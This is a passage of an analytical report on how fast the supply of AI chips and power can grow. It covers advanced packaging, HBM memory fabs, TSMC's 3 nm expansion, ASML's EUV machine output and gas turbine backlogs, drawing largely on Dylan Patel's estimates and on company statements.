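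These companies matter for supply elasticity because their small market shares give them less reason than TSMC to limit expansion. But they buy some of their machines and substrates from TSMC's suppliers, so some of their expansion may slow TSMC's.

Intel offers a different technique, EMIB, which replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate. EMIB therefore needs much less silicon but still depends on the scarce substrates. Intel is promoting a newer version, EMIB-T, for custom AI chips from companies such as Google and Amazon, according to AsiaAI.FYI.

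Customers cannot switch quickly from TSMC's CoWoS to Intel's EMIB. TrendForce notes that companies settle most chip designs one to three years in advance, and a package designed for CoWoS would need rework for EMIB. Accelerators already in production are therefore likely to stay with TSMC, and EMIB will mainly help with designs that ship from 2027 or 2028. TrendForce expects the worst of the shortage to be easing by then anyway.

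### Why HBM takes so much silicon

HBM and the ordinary memory in phones and PCs are both DRAM made on similar wafers, but a wafer of HBM stores only a quarter to a third as much data. Vertical wires through the silicon and the circuits for a very wide connection to the processor take up some of the area on each chip in an HBM stack. One bad chip can also ruin a whole stack, so more of the output is wasted.

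In the Patel interview, the host Dwarkesh Patel says HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Dylan Patel uses four. The analyst Jim Handy estimates about three, according to Borecraft's *Taiwan semiconductor packaging revenue tracker* (2026). Borecraft infers that if HBM is 10% of output, it uses nearly 30% of wafers. That is slightly too high for Handy's estimate. If 10% of all bits are HBM, at three times the area they use 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of the wafers. At four times the area, they use 31%.

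Accelerator designers accept this drawback because HBM is far faster. The stacks sit along the edges of the processor, where space is limited. According to Patel, one stack of HBM4, the latest generation, sends about 2.5 terabytes a second across roughly 11 to 13 millimeters of edge. Ordinary DDR5 memory would send 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in the same space, 20 to 40 times less. An accelerator with ordinary memory would have more memory capacity, but its processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

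Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators needs about 170,000 DRAM wafers, compared with 61,000 advanced logic wafers. Storing even slightly more data on each DRAM wafer would therefore save a lot of fab space.

### Why cleanrooms are the limit

Memory makers used to get much of their output growth by shrinking memory cells, which puts more bits on each wafer without a new building. This is becoming harder. Kim Woo-hyun, the chief financial officer of SK Hynix, said in October 2026 that the company faced growing limits on raising output this way (정 and 황, 2026, *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*). Patel expects makers to start stacking memory cells vertically around the end of the decade, which would greatly increase the bits per wafer but require them to replace much of their fab equipment.

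Shrinking memory cells no longer helps much, so growth requires more wafers and more machines to process them. According to Patel, memory makers don't have the cleanroom space for those machines. Memory prices were low for several years and the makers lost money in 2023, so they built no new fabs for three to four years. He thinks cleanroom space will be the main limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027, and that the supply of EUV machines will be the main limit later in the decade.

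The glut of 2023 thus left makers without the cleanrooms they needed in 2026, when memory sold at three times the old price.

### From demand to new memory fabs

According to Patel, the memory industry reacted slowly. In 2024, SemiAnalysis was arguing that AI models that reason at length would need much more memory, because a model has to store data about all the text it is working on. The higher demand took about a year to show up in memory prices. Makers then took three to six months to start building fabs, which take two years to complete. Patel concludes that little new fab space will be available before late 2027 or 2028.

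The three delays add up to 39 to 42 months. Patel said in March 2026 that his firm had been making the argument for a year and a half to two years, which means it began between March and September 2024. Counting from then gives a date between June 2027 and March 2028, slightly earlier than Patel's own. More than a third of the delay comes before construction starts, and a memory maker that had acted on the forecast could have had the same fab 15 to 18 months sooner.

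SK Hynix has published dates for its new site at Yongin, south of Seoul, and they support the two-year construction time.

| Part of the Yongin site | Start of construction | Cleanroom opening or completion | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1, phase 1 | February 2025 | February 2027 (first cleanroom) | 24 |
| Fab 1, phase 2 | April 2026 | June 2028 (completion) | 26 |
| Fab 2 | July 2027 | June 2029 (first cleanroom) | 23 |

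Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster* gives the start date for phase 1. *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026) gives the dates for phase 2, and Edaily gives those for Fab 2. All the end dates are still plans, although phase 1 was more than 85% complete in early November 2026.

SK Hynix will open the first cleanroom at Yongin in February 2027, 24 months after breaking ground. Installing and testing machines will take another eight to ten months, so the first volume wafers will ship in the fourth quarter, 32 to 34 months after ground-breaking, and output will ramp up after that. Packaging adds at least eight weeks, so hardly any accelerators sold in 2027 will contain memory from Yongin.

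The Yongin dates support Patel's conclusion more than his explanation for it. In April 2024 SK Hynix signed an agreement with the city of Yongin about early construction, and in February 2025 it broke ground on phase 1, before the large price increases. High prices therefore did not cause phase 1, which was already committed. They may have brought it forward slightly, since in February 2026 SK Hynix moved the opening of the first cleanroom from May 2027 to February 2027.

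Phase 2 is a better test of the response to prices. TrendForce (2026) reports that, in the same announcement, SK Hynix committed 21.6 trillion won (about $15 billion) to the first fab, including five more cleanrooms. Construction of phase 2 began two months later. If memory prices took off in the second half of 2025, this fits well with a delay of three to six months. But phase 2 will not be complete until June 2028. If its machines also need eight to ten months, volume production will start in early 2029, unless SK Hynix opens part of the cleanroom early. So the first memory fab space built in response to the boom may produce little before the end of 2028.

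Fab 2 will take even longer. SK Hynix will make HBM and other advanced DRAM there, according to w.media's *SK hynix invests US$ 38.1 billion in two new AI memory fabs*. If the cleanroom is ready in June 2029, volume wafers would follow in early 2030, more than three years after the company announced its plans in 2026. The site already has nearly all the power and water infrastructure the fab needs to start, so a maker without a prepared site would probably take longer.

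HBM from a new fab takes about two to four years, with most projects in the upper half of that range. SK Hynix is only one of three makers, and spare cleanrooms at Samsung or Micron could have added supply sooner. Patel's account suggests that they had none, since Micron resorted to buying another company's fab and Samsung was trying hard to get more output from its existing ones.

SK Hynix is also trying to respond faster to changes in demand. Kim said that the company would build the shells of its new fabs early, open the cleanrooms in stages, and install machines according to demand. With a cleanroom already finished, it could perhaps add output within a year. If prices fall, the machines are the easiest part to postpone. This plan would make supply more elastic in the 2030s than it is now.

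In June 2026, SK Hynix said it would complete all four Yongin fabs by 2033, 12 years ahead of its old plan, but warned that this would still not meet projected demand for AI memory (Wang 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

### Faster ways to get memory

Micron avoided constructing a building by buying an existing fab. According to Patel, the fab is in Taiwan and belonged to a company that made older kinds of chips. The purchase saves up to two years, though Micron still has to install memory equipment, which takes SK Hynix eight to ten months in a new cleanroom. Few suitable fabs are for sale, and each one Micron buys stops making what it made before.

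Converting other kinds of fabs is slower. Patel says a company cannot quickly turn a logic fab, or a fab for NAND (the flash memory used for storage), into a DRAM fab because the mix of machines is too different. Even moving an existing DRAM fab to the next generation of DRAM takes a lot of new equipment.

The quickest way to increase HBM supply is to use existing DRAM wafers for HBM instead of ordinary memory. AI chips already use most of the HBM, but phones, PCs and other consumer devices still account for more than half of all memory demand, according to Patel. Memory makers can therefore still divert wafers from consumer memory to HBM, provided they have enough equipment to stack and test the extra HBM.

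Suppose memory makers produce 100 wafers, of which 20 are HBM, and an ordinary wafer stores 3.5 times as much data as an HBM wafer. If they switch ten ordinary wafers to HBM, HBM output rises by 50%, ordinary memory output falls by 12.5%, and total memory output falls by about 8%. The supply of HBM can therefore be quite elastic within a year even while total memory supply shrinks.

Higher memory prices reduce demand from makers of consumer devices. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, which used to cost $3 to $4 a gigabyte and, by Patel's estimate, cost about $12 in March 2026. That adds about $100 to the phone's cost, or $150 with the increase in storage prices. Apple can absorb some of the increase or charge more. Makers of cheap phones have thinner margins, and memory is a larger part of their costs. Patel's analysts reported that the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Oppo were cutting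 production of low-end and mid-range phones by half.

SemiAnalysis projected that worldwide phone sales, once 1.4 billion a year and recently about 1.1 billion, might fall to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. This is only one firm's projection, and such a fall would be extraordinary, but it allows a rough estimate of how much memory AI could gain.

If 300 million fewer phones were sold in a year, phone makers would need 1.8 billion fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, assuming 6 gigabytes per phone because most would be cheap models. The wafers for that DRAM could instead yield 450 to 600 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 5.6 to 7.5 million accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, as in Nvidia's older H100. Newer accelerators hold more than three times as much, so the same HBM would equip only about two million of them.

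The amount is large, but the cheap phones that disappear first contain the least memory, so halving phone sales would free much less than half the memory in phones. The change also takes time. Apple's memory contracts last from three months to a year, and Patel expects the company to adjust fully only with its next phone. After that, each additional wafer has to come from customers willing to pay more to keep it.

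## Chip fabs and lithography machines

AI firms could at first expand their supply of accelerator logic dies more easily than their supply of memory, because phones and PCs still used most of the world's advanced logic wafers. AI firms now want more wafers than can easily be shifted from those products. New fabs take years to build, and they need EUV machines from ASML, whose own production is hard to expand.

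### From decision to full volume

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, called a node, after a length in nanometers, such as 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. The numbers no longer match any real dimension, but a lower number means smaller transistors. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use mostly 3 nm dies.

TSMC says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp. It doesn't break these totals down by stage, but the milestones of its first Arizona fab allow a rough estimate of each stage's length.

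| Stage | First Arizona fab | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Site, permits and preparation | announcement in May 2020 to start of construction in April 2021 | 11 months |
| Shell | to completed structure in July 2022 | 15 months |
| Cleanroom | to first machines in December 2022 | 5 months |
| Installation and testing | to first engineering wafers in April 2024 | 16 months |
| Qualification | to volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024 | 6 to 8 months |
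| Ramp | still under way in July 2026 | at least 19 months |

The stages overlap more than the table suggests, since contractors usually start on the cleanroom before the structure is complete. Even so, after the building was ready for machines at 20 months, TSMC needed another 22 to 24 months to reach volume production. Faster construction alone could have removed less than half of the delay.

The later stages are slow because, according to Patel, a wafer passes through thousands of steps and a fault in one can spoil the work of all the others. Engineers find many of these faults only by running more wafers, so adding construction crews does not speed up these stages.

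A fab can be built faster if it copies an existing process than if it needs a new one. In July 2026, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new node, building capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. TSMC plans to start volume production on its next node, A14, in 2028, so it has already done most of that work, but a competitor starting today would have to do all of it.

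### Taiwan and Arizona

TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached its target. On TSMC's April call, Wei said the company would break with this practice and build three more 3 nm fabs because of AI demand. TSMC announced a fourth in October, according to 张.

| New 3 nm fab | Volume production, April 2026 plan | October 2026 plan | Full volume, if the ramp takes one to two years |
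|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan | first half of 2027 | first half of 2027 | early 2028 to mid-2029 |
| Arizona, second fab | second half of 2027 | third quarter of 2027 | third quarter of 2028 to third quarter of 2029 |
| Tainan, additional fab | not yet announced | first half of 2028 | early 2029 to mid-2030 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |

None of the four fabs is likely to run at full volume before 2028, five years after AI demand took off. TSMC expanded capacity at other nodes in the meantime, but decided late to build more 3 nm fabs.

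TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, against the two to three that Wei gives as normal, so building there added somewhere between half a year and a year and a half. Counting from the announcement exaggerates the gap between Taiwan and Arizona, because TSMC seems to announce its Taiwanese fabs when they are well advanced. By that measure, the additional Tainan fab would take at most 20 months to reach volume production, and the first Arizona fab took at least 53. TSMC already runs a cluster of fabs in Tainan, with trained staff and suppliers close by, and it had none of this in Arizona in 2021.

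The penalty seems to be shrinking. At the second Arizona fab, engineers were moving in machines in October 2026, and TSMC had just brought volume production forward slightly, to the third quarter of 2027. If installation began that autumn, TSMC will take about a year to get from installation to volume production, which took nearly two years at the first fab. Wei credits experience gained in Arizona. TSMC's experience making 3 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2022 probably also helps.

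Arizona remains more expensive than Taiwan. According to 张, TSMC expects the ramp of its overseas fabs to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin over the next several years. TSMC keeps its newest nodes in Taiwan at first, because the engineers who run a new process need to work closely with those who developed it. Any shortage of the latest chips therefore depends mainly on how fast TSMC can build in Taiwan.

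In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would pay for about four more fabs, possibly more counting packaging plants. He declined to give dates and said the schedule would depend on the market, so it would be a mistake to count these fabs as committed yet.

### TSMC's spending

TSMC's budget for plant and equipment shows how its view of demand changed during 2026. In April the company expected to spend near the top of its January range of $52 billion to $56 billion, and in July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). TSMC spent $101 billion in the previous three years combined.

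Capacity does not rise in direct proportion to spending. Wei attributed the July increase partly to higher machine prices. TSMC also spent only $40.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so it would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth, 40% more than in the third, to reach the bottom of its range. It may well do so, since payments often fall due when machines arrive, but a shortfall would be the first sign of late deliveries.

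Analysts expect TSMC's budget to keep growing. 张 cites 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average forecast of $75 billion. By Wei's timetable, a fab that TSMC starts with that money would begin volume production in 2029 or 2030.

Wei has also explained why TSMC does not build everything its customers ask for. He believes that each customer is honest about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because they cannot all win the market share they are planning for. TSMC therefore discounts the total, and sends staff to check on the progress of data centers so that its chips do not end up in storage. This is a sensible defense against inflated orders, but if the customers turn out to be right, TSMC will have built too little and will need years to catch up. In July, an analyst suggested that demand for the most advanced chips exceeded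 supply by 30% to 50%. Wei gave no figure but called the gap very big.

### What TSMC can supply sooner

TSMC can make more 3 nm wafers without building a new fab. It is converting 5 nm machines in Tainan to 3 nm work, and it shifts some production steps between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines when one has spare machines. It is also trying to get more wafers out of every fab, and it is closing two old fabs that work with smaller wafers so that it can use their space for leading-edge production.

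Converting a machine from 5 nm to 3 nm production adds 3 nm capacity but removes 5 nm capacity. AI systems also need 5 nm chips, though far fewer. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin accelerators requires about 55,000 3 nm wafers and 6,000 5 nm wafers.

TSMC does not publish how much these measures add, but its sales figures give some indication. 3 nm chips made up 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33% in the third, while the company's total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3 nm sales rose by about 70% in half a year, and 5 nm sales hardly changed. TSMC achieved this increase before any of the new 3 nm fabs had opened.

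Most of this increase probably came from capacity TSMC had already committed to, so it is weaker evidence of very elastic supply than it seems. Machines that produced wafers for sale in the third quarter must have been in place by about the spring, and TSMC would have ordered many of them in 2025 or earlier. Some of the increase is also seasonal, because phone makers buy less in the first quarter.

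A better measure is how far TSMC exceeded its own plans. In April it expected revenue to grow by more than 30% in 2026, and by October it expected 44%. Revenue would then be at most about 11% higher than the April forecast implied (1.44 ÷ 1.30). Even this probably overstates the extra output, since companies tend to forecast cautiously and 2 nm wafers sell for more than older ones.

### Wafers from phones

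AI firms can also get wafers that phone makers give up. Patel says Apple used the vast majority of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2025. As Apple moves its phone chips to 2 nm, Nvidia takes over much of the 3 nm capacity, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to have more than 70% of it by 2027. Getting capacity this way is faster than building a 3 nm fab, but it works only because TSMC is building 2 nm fabs for Apple. TSMC expects its yearly 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

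TSMC's accounts suggest that Patel exaggerates when he argues that phones and PCs have almost no fab capacity left to give up to AI chips. Phones still brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 26% in the first. In dollars, phone revenue rose slightly, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion, although the number of wafers may have fallen because 2 nm wafers have a higher price.

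The remaining phone wafers, however, will be harder for AI chipmakers to get. The memory shortage has mainly hurt cheap phones, and Wei said that high-end ones continued to sell well. Makers of high-end phones use the most advanced chips and can afford them. TSMC also has a reason to keep these customers, since losing them would leave it heavily dependent on AI. Patel says TSMC likewise prefers to give wafers to Amazon's ordinary processors over Amazon's AI chips, because it considers the processor business more stable. TSMC denies that it favors any customer.

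### Google's late request

Google's experience in 2025 shows how little extra supply a large buyer could get at short notice. Google designs accelerators called TPUs, and TSMC makes them. According to Patel, Google's planned TPU supply rose several times over about six weeks early in the third quarter of 2025. Many of the extra chips were for the AI developer Anthropic, which had seen its own need for them before Google did. The increase was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC.

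Google's own AI products then quickly became popular, and Google asked TSMC for more capacity. TSMC replied that it had sold out. It could perhaps add 5% to 10% for 2026, but any larger increase would have to wait until 2027.

TSMC does not appear to have named a price at which Google could have bought more wafers, so this is not a measured elasticity. If Google had offered 50% more per wafer and received only 5% to 10% more wafers, the elasticity of supply to Google over roughly a year would have been 0.1 to 0.2. The elasticity for the whole market would be even lower if TSMC took some of those wafers from other customers.

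Nvidia did better because it asked earlier. It placed orders it could not cancel, possibly with deposits, and checked that its other suppliers could keep up. When a fab is full, an early commitment secures more wafers than a high bid, partly by TSMC's choice. Wei said in July that he does not want to raise prices suddenly, because some customers would not survive it.

Patel based this account on data about wafer orders and data centers, and admits that it is his own interpretation. Still, the 5% to 10% figure is close to the 11% by which TSMC expects to beat its April forecast.

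### From EUV machines to gigawatts

Patel forecasts that EUV machines will become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. He bases this on an estimate of how many machines are needed to make the chips for one gigawatt of data centers.

An EUV machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer that has a light-sensitive coating. A 3 nm wafer needs about 70 such patterns, and about 20 of them require EUV. The rest are coarser, and fabs print them with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. For a gigawatt of Rubin accelerators:

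55,000 wafers × 20 exposures = 1.1 million EUV exposures

The 5 nm wafers and about 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million EUV exposures. Patel does not break down the 0.9 million exposures that these wafers add, but they average about five per wafer, which is plausible because memory uses EUV for only a few layers.

A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

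75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 591,000 exposures a year

2 million ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to three and a half machines per gigawatt of yearly chip output. He counts 250 to 300 machines already in use, and expects ASML to make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. If output rises evenly between 2027 and 2030, that adds around 430, for a total of 680 to 730. About 700 machines could produce chips for 200 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

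The arithmetic is correct, so the result depends on the assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time, using 3.4 machines per gigawatt instead of Patel's rounded figure.

| Assumption | Gigawatts a year in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Patel's inputs, with every machine serving AI | 207 |
| Machines delivered during 2030 arrive too late to count | 177 |
| A gigawatt needs 2.5 million exposures instead of 2 million | 166 |
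| AI gets half of all exposures | 103 |

The largest correction is for AI's share of advanced chips, because phones, PCs, ordinary servers and cars also need them, and Patel acknowledges that AI will not get everything. The delivery date requires a smaller but more certain correction. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and then rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months, so few of the machines it ships in 2030 will make chips for that year's data centers.

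The same method gives 74 to 89 gigawatts for the machines in use in early 2026. Patel estimates that the US is adding only about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. Even though the world total is higher and the oldest machines process fewer than 75 wafers an hour, much of the world's EUV capacity seems to be serving something other than AI. That is hard to reconcile with Patel's view that there is little left for AI to take.

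Because gigawatts measure electrical power, a limit of 200 gigawatts a year would still allow computing capacity to grow as newer chips do more calculations per watt.

### Why ASML cannot expand quickly

ASML's machine has four main parts, and each is difficult to make. The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. It hits tiny droplets of tin three times each with a laser, so that the tin gives off light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Glass would absorb this light, so the machine steers it with about 18 curved mirrors. Their most important supplier is the German company Carl Zeiss. Each mirror has many extremely thin coatings, and a small defect in any of them can ruin the mirror. The other two parts are stages, one for the mask and one for the wafer. They accelerate in opposite directions at up to 9 g, yet must stay aligned to within a few nanometers.

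Zeiss has to make only about 1,100 mirrors a year to supply 60 lithography machines, which is too few for mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do this work, and new staff take a long time to train. ASML's supply chain contains over ten thousand companies, counting suppliers of suppliers, and a shortage at any of the specialized ones can delay the whole machine.

Patel says that ASML and Zeiss also had not tried to expand as fast as they could, because chip equipment makers have lived through many busts and did not believe the forecasts for AI. He says each company in the supply chain plans for a little less than its customers want, so an AI developer's forecast is much smaller by the time it has passed through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to Zeiss.

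Higher prices have done little to increase the supply of lithography machines. The three and a half machines needed to supply a gigawatt of data centers cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centers cost about $50 billion. If the machines last ten years, they cost about 0.24% as much as all the data centers they help to fill, so chipmakers could pay several times the current price without much effect on the cost of AI. But according to Patel, ASML has never raised its prices by more than the machines improved. Even if it did, new mirror makers would need more than a year to gain the necessary experience.

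### ASML's newer plans

ASML has raised its plans since Patel made his estimate in March 2026. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Patel's estimate starts slightly higher, at 70, but reaches 100 only around 2030, so ASML could get there about two years earlier.

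Output is rising faster than Patel's description of the supply chain suggests. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of ASML's July earnings call, says that the 65 machines are an increase of more than 45% on the year before. ASML must therefore have shipped about 45 in 2025, and would nearly double that by 2027. The summary also says that further increases depend on coordination with suppliers and better use of existing factories. ASML can probably increase output this quickly because it does not have to wait for new buildings.

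By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in either 2027 or 2028, and that the company was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase for 2028 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, which should make it safer for ASML and Zeiss to invest. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, but it is unlikely to add much output before 2028 or 2029.

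TSMC seems less worried. In July its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he saw no bottleneck to its expansion because TSMC plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. In October he conceded that equipment was in short supply but again said that TSMC plans ahead. Both companies may be right, since TSMC may already have secured the machines it needs, in which case the shortage will mainly affect chipmakers that ordered later.

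Faster production at ASML would raise the number of machines in use in 2030 by a smaller percentage than it raises annual output, because chipmakers would have had most of those machines anyway. If ASML makes 65, 85 and 110 machines in successive years and then stays at 110 a year, the world will have about 755 by the end of 2030, enough for 223 gigawatts. If production instead keeps growing by 30% a year, ASML will make about 186 machines in 2030, nearly double Patel's figure. The total would then be about 860 machines and 255 gigawatts, 23% more than his inputs give.

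### Faster machines

Patel says he ignored improvements to the machines for simplicity, but this is a large omission from his estimate. The price of an EUV machine is projected to reach $400 million by 2028, up from $150 million, and he says its capabilities have more than doubled, especially its speed. ASML is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 watts to 1,000. A brighter source exposes each wafer faster, although output would not double, because the machine also spends time moving and aligning wafers.

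Suppose, as an illustration, that the machines ASML delivers from 2026 to 2030 are on average 50% faster than Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour, and that older machines do not improve. The same 700 machines could then supply 270 gigawatts a year, more than ASML would achieve by raising its output 30% every year. Chipmakers can also upgrade some of the machines they already own to run faster, without waiting for new ones.

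ASML also sells a newer EUV machine, called High-NA, which prints finer patterns and can replace several standard exposures with one. Intel now uses it in volume production for some layers of its Panther Lake processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). TSMC does not plan to adopt it until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough. A High-NA machine prints only half as large an area per exposure, which is a drawback for AI chips because their dies are large. High-NA will therefore add little to the supply of accelerators this decade.

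### Older nodes

Chipmakers can produce 7 nm chips without EUV by patterning the same layer several times with DUV machines, as Chinese fabs do. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggests making AI chips this way if EUV machines run short. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, performs about 312 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, and the much newer B100 performs only about three times as many. Better design accounts for part of that gap, and Nvidia could use those design improvements in a new 7 nm chip.

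Dylan Patel replies that a chip's raw speed is a poor guide to how fast it runs large models, because these models run on many chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, spread a model over 160 chips. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between chips in a rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. Less advanced chips each do less of the work, so more data has to cross the slow connections. In one comparison, Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran such models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, although their raw speed was only two or three times as high.

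This example is weaker than it looks. He acknowledges that Hopper and Blackwell use the same node, so the twentyfold gap comes from design and networking rather than smaller transistors. Some of those improvements would also work at 7 nm, though he says others would not. The comparison does show that simply restarting production of old designs would be a poor substitute.

Using older nodes would also shift the shortage elsewhere, because the same computing power would need more dies, and so more packaging and electricity, and the memory would still need EUV. ASML can at least supply the machines, since it plans to raise its capacity for the most advanced DUV machines from around 130 in 2026 to about 170 in 2027. Patel thinks AI firms might turn to 7 nm if computing power becomes valuable enough. This option would be expensive, but it means a shortage of EUV machines would slow the growth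 of computing power rather than stop it.

### Terafab

Elon Musk plans to address the shortage by building his own fabs, in a project called Terafab. On Wei's timetable, a fab started in early 2026 would begin volume production in 2028 or early 2029 and reach full volume between 2029 and 2031. A newcomer without its own manufacturing process would normally take longer.

Terafab also needs ASML's machines. Patel says Musk wants to make a million wafers a month, which no company has achieved on any single node. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, this would take about 400 machines, or nearly four years of ASML's output at the rate it is considering for 2028. Unless ASML expands further, selling machines to Terafab would leave fewer for TSMC, Samsung, Intel and memory makers.

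The project could still help if it supplies buildings and money. By October 2026, TSMC was discussing with Terafab whether it could use some of the planned capacity. 张 reports that Wei was open to different forms of cooperation but insisted that TSMC would have to run the fabs. TSMC was also assessing Texas as a site for its own fabs. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who took the October call as a sign that TSMC was becoming more open about its bargaining power.

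Such an arrangement would supply the missing process and experienced staff, and TSMC would get cleanrooms without paying for them alone. It would not shorten installation or the ramp, and TSMC's engineers are already busy with almost 20 other plants. With no agreement as of October, Terafab is unlikely to add many AI chips before the end of the decade.

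## Large power plants, grid connections and transmission lines

Waiting for new power plants or a larger grid is the slowest way to get electricity for accelerators. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that building a data center usually takes 18 to 36 months, while grid work takes 5 to 10 years. Individual projects vary widely, and some spend most of that time in a queue.

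The totals below cover the time from the decision to go ahead until the first regular supply of power or, for transformers, from order to delivery.

| Project | Main stages | Typical total | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | permits, turbine order, construction, testing | 4 to 7 years | queue for turbines |
| Restarted reactor | inspection, repairs, regulator's approval, fuel loading | 3 to 4 years | repairs and approval |
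| New reactor | license, construction, testing | about 15 years in the US, less in China | construction |
| Large transformer | design, materials, assembly, testing | 2 to 4 years | full factories |
| Grid connection for a data center | application, study, grid upgrades, testing | 2 to 10 years | crowded grids and queues |
| High-voltage line | planning, route, permits, construction | 4 to 8 years, sometimes over 15 | permits and land |

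### Gas plants and the turbine queue

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second, which supplies about a third of the power. The developer needs a site, a gas pipeline, an air permit and a grid connection as well as the turbines. Epoch AI estimates that building a very large plant takes two to three years if the equipment arrives on time. Equipment is often late at present because the three main turbine makers have orders for years ahead.

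| Maker | Backlog in mid-2026 | Yearly output | Expansion plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, of which 53 GW are firm orders | 20 GW from the third quarter of 2026 | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15 to 16 GW in fiscal 2026 | about 40% more large turbines from 2027, 25% more medium ones by 2028 |
| Mitsubishi | 32 or 35 GW | no comparable figure | double its 2024 capacity |

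GE Vernova's output targets come from GE Vernova (2026), and the split of its backlog comes from Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The other 63 gigawatts of that backlog are slot reservations, which hold a place in the factory schedule for customers who have not yet placed a firm order. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives Siemens Energy's backlog and output and both Mitsubishi backlogs. Utility Dive reports that Siemens Energy plans to make 15 more large turbines a year on top of about 35, and 20 more medium ones on top of 80.

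GE Vernova's backlog looks much larger than Siemens Energy's mainly because it includes reservations, but Siemens Energy has more firm orders. Siemens Energy's firm backlog was about 60 gigawatts in March 2026, and the company expected 90 to 100 gigawatts, including reservations, by the end of September, according to S&P Global.

Dividing GE Vernova's backlog by its output gives a wait of 5.8 years, but output is rising. If the company delivers 10 gigawatts in the second half of 2026, 20 in 2027, 24 in 2028, 27 in 2029 and 30 in 2030, it will have delivered 111 of the 116 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and will deliver the rest early in 2031. This fits chief executive Scott Strazik's statement in July that the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A new customer at that time would therefore have waited roughly five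 years. Without the reservations, the same factories would clear the backlog by the end of 2028.

The wait at Siemens Energy is about three years. The company had sold its production slots until fiscal 2028, and its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, so the wait will probably lengthen.

Crosier and colleagues' estimate of five to seven years for new gas turbines is thus too long for the turbine alone. It is about right for the whole plant if the buyer is at the back of GE Vernova's queue, since installation and testing take another year or more after the turbine arrives. A Siemens Energy customer might have power in four to five years. Most of this time is the wait for the turbine, during which a developer can get permits and build the rest of the plant. A company that reserved a turbine in 2024 could finish years before one that started in 2026, even if construction took both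 the same time.

Customers may also give up some of their reservations. GE Vernova converted 10 gigawatts of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would take about a year and a half to convert the remaining 63 gigawatts. If customers gave up 25% of those remaining reservations, the backlog of orders and reservations would fall to about 100 gigawatts.

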